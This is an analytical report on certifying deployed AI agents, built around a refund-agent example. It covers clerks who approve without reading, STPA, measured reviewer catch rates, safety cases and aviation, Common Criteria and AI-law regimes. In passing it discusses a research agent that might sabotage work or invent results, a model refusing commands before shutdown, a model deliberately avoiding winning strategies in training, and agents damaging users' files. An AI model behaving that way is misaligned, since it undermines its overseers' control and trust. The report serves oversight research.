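Even a payment program that keeps one total per claim depends on a person to give the approvals it checks for. If the clerk clicks "approve" on every request without reading it, the shop pays whatever the agent requests, even if the program's proof is flawless and the certificates for the model, the agent and the payment program all remain valid. The shop doesn't break its own rule, since a person with the right authority approved each payment. A certificate that rules this out has to cover the clerk, and only the deployed system includes the clerk.

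Reviewers like this clerk appear often in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, because asking would have meant hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

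In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) argues more broadly that a well-aligned model can cause harm in an institution with poor incentives or weak oversight. One of his examples, a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, supports this only weakly, because testing the model on matched pairs of applications could have exposed the bias. The approvals given without reading are a better example, because no test of the model or the software could reveal them.

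### Accidents as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Thomas (2024), in *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, explains that STAMP treats accidents as "a control problem, not just a failure problem". An accident can come from a flawed requirement or from an interaction between parts that all work as designed.

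In this model, a controller acts on its picture of whatever it controls, called a process model, and updates that picture from feedback. The 2024 version of Thomas's *STPA Introduction* gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly represents the craft as being on the ground. The clerk's process model may also include a false belief, that the agent has already checked the photo.

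STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the matching method of analysis, which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out in detail. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and which feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, the commands that cause a hazard in some situation.
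4. Work out what could bring each of them about.

VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a hazard as a state that designers can eliminate or control. For the shop, the losses are paying invalid claims and leaving honest customers unpaid. The hazards are an approved invalid claim and a valid claim with no decision. A dishonest customer is not a hazard, because designers cannot eliminate or control a customer's dishonesty.

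Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and derives a constraint from each unsafe action by stating when the controller must or must not give the command. Here is the result for the clerk's command "approve":

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clerk leaves a valid $600 claim undecided | A second clerk receives any claim that has waited 48 hours |
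| Given | The clerk approves an invalid $600 claim | The clerk approves only after comparing the claim with the photo and the order |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The clerk approves, and the customer then changes the claim | Any change to a claim cancels its approval |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval remains usable after the payment | Each approval permits one payment and expires after a day |

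Software can enforce three of these constraints but can only encourage the one about comparing the evidence. In the fourth step of the analysis, the analyst asks why a clerk would break that constraint. Perhaps the manager expects 200 decisions an hour, the screen doesn't show the photo, or nobody tells the clerk which approvals turned out to be wrong. If the quota is the cause, the remedy is a further constraint on the manager, who must not assign more requests than a clerk has time to read. Inspecting the agent's code would not reveal the need for this constraint.

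*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to a frontier AI system and the staff who control it. The unsafe control actions it identifies include an engineer shutting down a model too late, after the model has refused several commands, and an engineer shutting down a model that is working normally.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) first identify what each group of people values, then define losses as harm to those things. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. They turn the resulting requirements into rules that software can enforce. The rules always block some data flows, mandate or permit others, and require user confirmation only for doubtful ones. Asking for confirmation less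 often may itself make the system safer if users have limited attention. So far, the researchers have checked their approach in a formal model rather than a working agent.

### How many bad requests do reviewers catch?

STPA identifies ways the clerk could cause a hazard, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well people detect problems and intervene, how long they take and how heavy their load is, instead of checking that an approval button exists.

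Several groups have taken such measurements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counted how often people approved actions that went beyond an agent's task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the visible checks did not detect.

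| Study | What reviewers had to catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among routine ones | 143 of 1,053 (14%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code, which they also had to fix | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | An unsafe request | 54 of 120 (45%) |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | An action beyond the task | 142 of 238 (60%) |
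| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing the combined consequence | An unsafe request | 91 of 120 (76%) |

None of these groups reached 90%. The tasks in the table differ too much to yield a typical rate, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because the same post promotes an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, its figures from real use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when the question seems worth reading.

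Reviewers are also poor judges of their own reliability. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, reviewers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. Time was a better sign, since reviewers spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they missed it. The clerk's signed statement that they "carefully reviewed" a claim is therefore weak evidence, and the time between opening the claim and approving it is somewhat better.

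Whether a reviewer catches a problem depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. Hossain and colleagues study requests that look harmless alone but complete something forbidden, such as sending an approved auditor a file that an earlier step filled with confidential rows. The refund agent's second $300 request on one claim is another example. The reviewer can't see the problem from a prompt that reads "Pay $300?" unless it also says "This brings the total on the claim to $600."

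With the fuller display, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, which would cut a clerk's capacity from about 220 requests an hour to about 110. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (103 of 120 instead of 110). Most of the benefit came from giving reviewers more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts let them catch 81 unsafe requests, and the study was too small to show that arranging those facts around the consequence helps further. Better displays don't always improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

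### From 90% to 50%

The catch rate enters the claim about the system as a factor. If N invalid requests reach the clerks in a year and they catch a share c, the number they wrongly approve is

N × (1 − c)

Suppose the agent refers 10,000 claims above $500 to the clerks each year, and 200 of them are invalid. The clerks wrongly approve 20 if they catch 90% of the invalid claims, and 100 if they catch 50%. The number of bad payments is five times as high in the second case because the share of invalid claims that the clerks miss rises from 10% to 50%.

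Clerks are not overloaded all year. If a share w of the invalid requests arrives when they are, the expected number of bad payments is

200 × (0.1 + 0.4w)

A certificate that guarantees at most 25 a year on average holds only if w is at most about 6%. Because w is a share of invalid requests, not of working hours, the guarantee can fail because of two busy weeks before Christmas if dishonest customers time their requests for those weeks.

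A fall of this kind is realistic. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because reviewers can decline in this way, asking for more approvals can make the shop less safe. If the shop lowers its approval limit from $500 to $100, the clerks might see 300 invalid requests instead of 200. At the old limit they caught 90% of the 200, so the shop paid 20 large invalid claims plus the 100 small ones nobody reviewed. If the extra work lowers their catch rate to 50%, the shop pays 150 invalid claims instead of 120, and 100 of them are large. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, where safety is highest when the system refers only some of its actions. That result comes from a simulation on real scored data, not a study of people.

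The shop can measure c by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends inserting wrong requests into the normal queue and using software to stop them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. If clerks catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could, at the usual 95% confidence, be as low as 80%, which means 40 bad payments a year. Catching 900 of 1,000 would support a rate of at least 88%, or 24 bad payments, just within the promise. But planting 1,000 errors among 10,000 requests would get the clerks used to finding them, and might make them more alert than usual.

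### Safety cases: putting the evidence together

The shop now has a proof about code, test results for the agent and a catch rate for people. A safety case is a documented argument that uses such evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim. A certificate in this report's sense has most of these parts but lacks the argument that joins them.

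*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how such an argument can climb from training to deployment. In it, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The argument rests on four claims:

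1. Training has brought the agent close to optimal play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat larger fraction, ε.
4. In this deployment, an agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 3 applies the error rate from training to deployment, and claim 4 moves from the agent's errors to their effects. Claim 4 depends on the agent working in an offline data centre that the company resets after each fixed period of work. The argument fails where a few errors could do great harm.

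Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case in this form. Among other gaps, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately avoiding certain winning strategies during training. Their paper leaves the boxes for some of the evidence empty, so readers can see what is missing, which is harder with a report that concludes only that a system passed its tests.

The shop's case can have the same structure. Its top claim is that each year the clerks wrongly approve at most 25 payments above $500.

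| Level | Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served model | Customers reach the version that the engineers tested | Version record and file hash | The provider announces every change |
| Agent | At most 200 of the large claims it refers are invalid | Test of the whole agent on past claims | New claims resemble past ones |
| Agent's software | No payment above $500 goes out without a recorded approval | Proof | Nothing else can reach the bank account |
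| Deployed system | Clerks catch at least 88% of invalid requests | Planted errors | Clerks see no more requests per hour than in the test |

The calculation 200 × 0.12 = 24 assumes that clerks catch the agent's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. This could easily be false, because a photo that misled the agent may also mislead the clerk, while a tester's invented error may be easier to spot. The shop should therefore plant copies of mistakes the agent has made.

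Combining numbers from different components always needs this kind of justification. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes machine-readable safety claims that software passes along as engineers turn data into models and models into systems. The proposal deals well with claims that change form between stages. "This dataset contains no personal information" is true or false, but the corresponding claim about a model trained on the data is a measure of how well it resists leaking what it has memorised. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score and calls this conservative, but that score can be too high. If the models fail on different inputs, both are right on only 40% of inputs and the vote is tied on the rest.

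A safety case can also cover a person and an AI in combination. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for the AI and a human, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Comparing processes is sensible when there is no answer key, but reviewers can be consistent and both be wrong. The reviewers in the trial also worked independently. If a human reviewer later sees the AI's assessment first and copies it, the inconsistency rate will fall further, but the second review will be worthless.

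### Watching the assumptions after release

Each assumption in the shop's table can become false on an ordinary working day. Lee and colleagues recommend attaching safety performance indicators to the claims, with acceptable ranges that the developers declare in advance. A systematic review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), describes similar arrangements in other fields. For example, the safety case for SMIRK, an automotive system, includes a monitor for inputs unlike the system's training data.

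The shop could track requests per clerk per hour, the time clerks take to approve, the share they reject, and any payment in the bank's records without a matching approval. Waiting for confirmed bad payments would be too slow, and the count would be misleading because clerks who approve everything unread discover very few mistakes. A falling rejection rate could mean either that the agent has improved or that the clerks have stopped reading. The shop can plant errors to find out which.

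Indicators should have consequences for the certification. Hsu and colleagues give each certified deployment an expiry date and an "invalidation list" of changes that void the claim or require new tests. In their example, a bank uses an agent to handle payments that ordinary processing could not complete. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the agent's profile until it has retested the agent. This works only if the bank learns of the change, so it fails when the vendor updates the model without notice. Approval logs also count as evidence. If they show that reviewers accept actions reflexively, the deployment loses its classification as one in which a person approves every material action, regardless of the software's settings. Hsu and colleagues concede that thresholds for such judgements still need field testing, and that reviewers need protection against the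 measurements being used to punish them.

### Is a deployment too open-ended to certify?

Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because its makers built it to act without step-by-step instructions. A certifier therefore cannot make a claim about every possible situation. The usual response is to declare operating conditions, such as the operational design domain that Khlaaf recommends, and limit claims to those conditions. In Hsu and colleagues' version, the declaration covers how much the agent does alone, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

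The reply succeeds only if somebody can tell when the system has left those conditions. Software can enforce a limit of 100 requests per clerk per hour and send any requests above it to a supervisor. The shop can't check whether customers describe the damage honestly in the same way, because it would already need to know what the damage was.

A second objection is that nobody can test the claim before release, when there are no real customers and no tired clerks. Developers can address this by releasing the system in stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. The shop might at first let the agent pay claims of up to $50 without approval. The shop could then lose at most $50,000 over a stage of 1,000 claims, and a clean record would give the usual upper bound of 0.3% on the failure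 rate for such claims. That record is weak evidence about $500 claims, because a fraudster has less reason to bother with $50. Early results can also overstate how well the reviewers will perform later, because clerks are most attentive when the agent is new. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people lose vigilance and skill as an automated system takes over more of the work. The shop should therefore repeat the planted-error test at every stage instead of relying on the first result.

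Critics also object that making a separate case for each deployment takes too much work, but deployments of the same class can share much of it. Hsu and colleagues propose a baseline profile for platforms on which many companies or teams build agents. It sets a ceiling on what any agent there can do, and each agent's own profile refers to it. A single breach of the ceiling voids every profile that relies on it, which is severe but correct, because all those agents depended on the same claim. A proof of the platform's payment code could likewise serve every shop that uses it, though each shop would still have to measure its own clerks. Hsu and colleagues hold that a vendor's test results can support a deployment's claim but never replace it, and they find the deployment's own approval logs indispensable even at the highest level of assurance.

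The hardest objection concerns responsibility. When a bad payment goes through, the vendor can blame the shop's settings, the shop can blame the clerk, and the clerk can blame a screen that showed only "Pay $300?". Terren worries that such arrangements spread accountability across too many parties and leave the people harmed with little practical redress. A safety case can help by naming an owner for every claim and assumption, much as a contract between components records what each one must guarantee. The vendor would own the proof, the engineers the agent's test results, and the manager the limit on requests per hour.

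This settles who promised what, regardless of the duties the law places on the shop as the deployer, but it doesn't by itself make the division of responsibility fair. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users are now responsible for almost all oversight but rarely get the means to do it. If the shop's case makes the clerk responsible for the 88% catch rate while the manager remains free to double the queue, the clerk cannot guarantee that rate.

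## What aviation rules and AI law certify

Someone must be responsible for whatever is certified, so regulators usually certify something that one party controls. In aviation, the company that designs an aircraft is responsible for all of it, including the parts it bought from others. AI law divides responsibility between the companies that train models and those that build systems with them.

### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

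The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves designs by issuing type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, but not for flight software. Rushby explains the preference for whole systems by distinguishing properties that should hold "most of the time" from those that must hold "all the time". Engineers can predict the first kind fairly well from a system's parts, but the second kind tends to fail through unexpected interactions, like the one between Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. The regulator therefore examines the parts together, in one specific aircraft.

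DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, has five levels of rigour based on what a failure would do to the aircraft, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The same code may need level C in one aircraft and level A in another, so reading the code isn't enough to tell how much evidence it needs. The same is true of the program that reads photos for the refund agent, because its mistakes cost much more if the agent pays at once than if a clerk checks every claim.

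The FAA also approves some components, but approval does not establish that they will work in every aircraft. A technical standard order sets the minimum performance for one kind of article, such as altimeters or safety belts. A manufacturer that meets it receives an authorization covering the article's design and production, but not its installation. Whoever installs the altimeter in an aircraft must show that it works there and does not interfere with anything else. The FAA can also accept a reusable software component, such as an operating system, so that later applicants do not have to produce all the evidence again, but they must still show that their aircraft satisfies the assumptions the component depends on.

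Reuse has become more valuable as aircraft have changed. The autopilot and the flight management system used to have separate computers, but modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and rely on partitioning to keep the programs apart. According to Rushby, partitioning preserves the properties of existing programs when engineers add another, but it does not show that the programs' intended interactions are safe.

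A design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs the FAA's approval. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The holder of a component authorization can make minor changes without further approval but must apply again for a major one.

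Certifying the whole aircraft does not ensure that every assumption is correct. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967. A new flight control function, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly. Two aircraft crashed after this happened, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' responses. The transfer step from the software to the aircraft with its crew depended on the pilots responding as assumed, much as the shop's safety case depends on an alert clerk.

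### Reusing a certificate under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, allow more reuse. A vendor writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, its security functions and assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a certification body signs the result. Because the vendor chooses the target, a buyer has to read it to learn what the certificate covers.

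Composite evaluation applies to products such as bank cards, in which one company's payment software runs on another company's chip. A laboratory evaluates the chip once, including its resistance to attacks such as working out a secret key from the power it draws. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card can rely on that work under these conditions:

- The card uses the certified version of the chip.
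- The two security targets are compatible, and the software meets the chip certificate's assumptions about it.
- The software follows the chip maker's security guidance, for example by calculating a sensitive result twice and comparing the answers.
- The chip's laboratory supplies a report written for this purpose, and the report is no more than 18 months old.
- The second laboratory attacks the finished card.

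The first three conditions serve much the same purpose as Rushby's conditions for combining components. The other two are there in case the argument is wrong or out of date. An unchanged chip can become less secure as attackers learn new methods, so the evidence for its security can go out of date. If a vendor makes a minor change to a certified product, the certification body can extend the certificate to cover it after reviewing the vendor's analysis of its impact, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

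A similar scheme could cover the refund agent. The model's developer would give the shop's evaluator a recent report on the attacks it had tried and guidance that the scaffold must follow. The evaluator would then attack the finished agent. Checking compatibility would be the hard part. A chip maker can state precisely what its encryption function does, but a model developer mostly has failure rates. Gringras found that these can change a great deal from one scaffold to another.

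### Models and systems in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates a component from the product that contains it. According to the European Commission's AI Act service desk, recital 97 treats models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. If training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must assess and mitigate that risk. The provider can rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safety measures alone generally don't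 change the classification, because it depends on the model's capabilities and impact.

The duties for a system depend mainly on how it is used. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Paying refunds to shoppers is not on the list, so the rules for the shop's agent would mostly concern transparency, such as telling customers they are dealing with a machine. If the shop used the same agent to decide which customers were creditworthy, the agent would be a high-risk system.

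A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, all in relation to the system's intended purpose. It also covers the provider's quality management. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

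The assessment depends on its result carrying over from the system as designed to the system in use. The provider designs the means of human oversight and describes them in the instructions, and the customer supplies the people who carry it out. The Commission says these people need competence, training, authority and support. But the Act does not set a share of errors they must catch, so a system could pass its assessment and then be used in an office where the clerks approve every output.

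The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027.

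An AI safety component in an aircraft goes through aviation's own procedures rather than a separate AI Act assessment, but the European Union requires the officials who write aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component to include any part whose failure endangers people or property, even if it has no safety function. That definition would cover Rushby's example, the Concorde tyre.

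### Agents and modifications under the Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. The rules for models and for systems can therefore both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The 2026 regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that notified bodies use to state which kinds of system they are competent to assess.

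A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose a bank's credit agent moves to a new model version. If the bank's assessment covered only the old version and the new one makes less accurate decisions, the bank probably needs a new assessment. If the first assessment included a plan for updates and the tests each new version must pass, the bank might not need one. Such a plan works like a certificate for a stated range of models.

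The rule for models is much looser. The Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even when the provider sells them under new names. It chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody yet knows a better way to decide when a model counts as new. An update can therefore make a customer's assessment out of date even though the model is legally the same.

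If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Quantization and brief retraining use a tiny fraction of that amount, yet both can change which requests a model refuses. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so someone who removed a model's refusals with little compute might still qualify as a provider despite falling below the threshold.

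The law also leaves a gap for existing systems. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but gives them a reason to put off a redesign that would make a system safer.

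### What the US government examines before release

In the United States, federal pre-release review concentrates on cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

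None of this certifies alignment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, towards security. Researchers at IAPS, a policy institute, want the process to also cover biological and other dangers, and models that companies use only internally.

A cyber benchmark tests a model inside a scaffold that gives it the tools it needs to attack anything. If the model breaks into a test network, at least one scaffold makes it capable of doing so, and a skilled attacker could build a similar one. A low score shows only that the testers did not find such a scaffold, perhaps because they had just 30 days. The government therefore has stronger grounds for calling a model dangerous than for calling it safe.

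The published order doesn't specify the benchmark or the threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers will receive results only "as appropriate" and have little ability to challenge a designation. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so it was unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

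In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner also argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. He points to the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on June 12, which forced the company to withdraw them until July 1. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch. Conner works for an advocacy group that opposes the administration, but this sequence supports the claim that developers could not safely ignore such a request. Even if these clearances amount to licences, the public doesn't know what property the government checked. A shop therefore cannot treat the clearance of GPT-5.6 as evidence about how it handles refunds,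 or even about whether it is safe in general.

### State laws and system cards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and report serious incidents to the state. California does not approve the models; it mainly holds developers to their own commitments. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

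Under California's law, a developer can include the required report in a system card, the document that many developers publish with a new model. System cards were originally voluntary, and much of their content still is. Like a certificate, a system card names a model, describes tests and gives conclusions about risk. But the developer chooses most of the properties to assess and signs off on the conclusions itself, sometimes with results from outside testers. A card rarely states what would make it invalid.

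A shop that relies on a card has to infer for itself that the developer's test results apply to the version now being served, and that results from the developer's test scaffold apply to the shop's own agent. Abraham and Bucknall's findings on version labels show that there is little public evidence for the first inference. For the second, the card may report tests of agents, but not of the shop's agent with its tools and refund policy.

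The table compares the schemes. Only the first three lead to a certificate from an outside body in every case.

| Scheme | Object | Property | Evidence | Who signs | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | Design of a whole aircraft | Meets airworthiness rules | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Aviation regulator | A major change without approval |
| Aviation component authorization | One article, such as an altimeter | Minimum performance | Manufacturer's tests and design data | Aviation regulator | A major design change |
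| Common Criteria composite certificate | Product built on a certified platform | Meets its security target | Platform report and attacks on the whole product | Certification body | A major change without re-evaluation |
| AI Act duties for models | All versions from one pre-training run | Documented; systemic risks managed if the model poses them | Provider's documents and tests | Nobody; the provider answers to the Commission | Nothing lapses, but the provider must keep documents current |
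| AI Act conformity assessment | High-risk system with a stated purpose | Meets the high-risk requirements | Technical documentation and quality management | Provider, sometimes with a notified body | A substantial modification |
| US pre-release access | Model before release | Level of cyber capability | Classified benchmarks | Director of the National Security Agency designates covered models | Not public |
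| California's frontier law | Developer's procedures and each new model | Developer publishes its framework and follows it | Developer's reports | Developer | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report |
| System card | Named model or product | Whatever the developer reports | Developer's tests, sometimes outside tests | Developer | Usually not stated |

### Why schemes choose different levels

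Accountability is a reason to certify whole systems, because somebody has to answer for the result. Under the AI Act, a company that turns another firm's product into a high-risk system takes over this responsibility as its provider. The European Union now requires the original provider to supply documents, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing, with fines for refusing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that the product should not be turned into a high-risk system. A shop that ignored such a notice and used its refund agent for credit decisions would take on the provider's duties and have to negotiate for the evidence.

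Models are often easier for certifiers to examine than the systems built around them. Before release, a developer can give its model to testers, but there are no customers or clerks to examine yet. After release, a government could not inspect every company that uses the model. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that if officials are given access to models, a federal store of sensitive model details could become a target for attackers. Companies that build systems know their own staff and software well but usually cannot inspect the weights of a model they rent.

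Cost also explains much of what these rules certify. An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost of certification over hundreds of nearly identical aircraft, and a chip maker over millions of cards. Deployed agents differ in their prompts, tools and staff, so a full assessment of each would be expensive. The AI Act limits this expense by requiring assessments only for high-risk uses. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no obligations.

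The shop would have to arrange most of the refund agent's certification by contract. It could ask the payment program's vendor for a Common Criteria certificate whose security target includes the $500 rule. The evaluation could cost more than the rule would save a small shop, so the request is realistic only if the vendor sells the same program to many shops.
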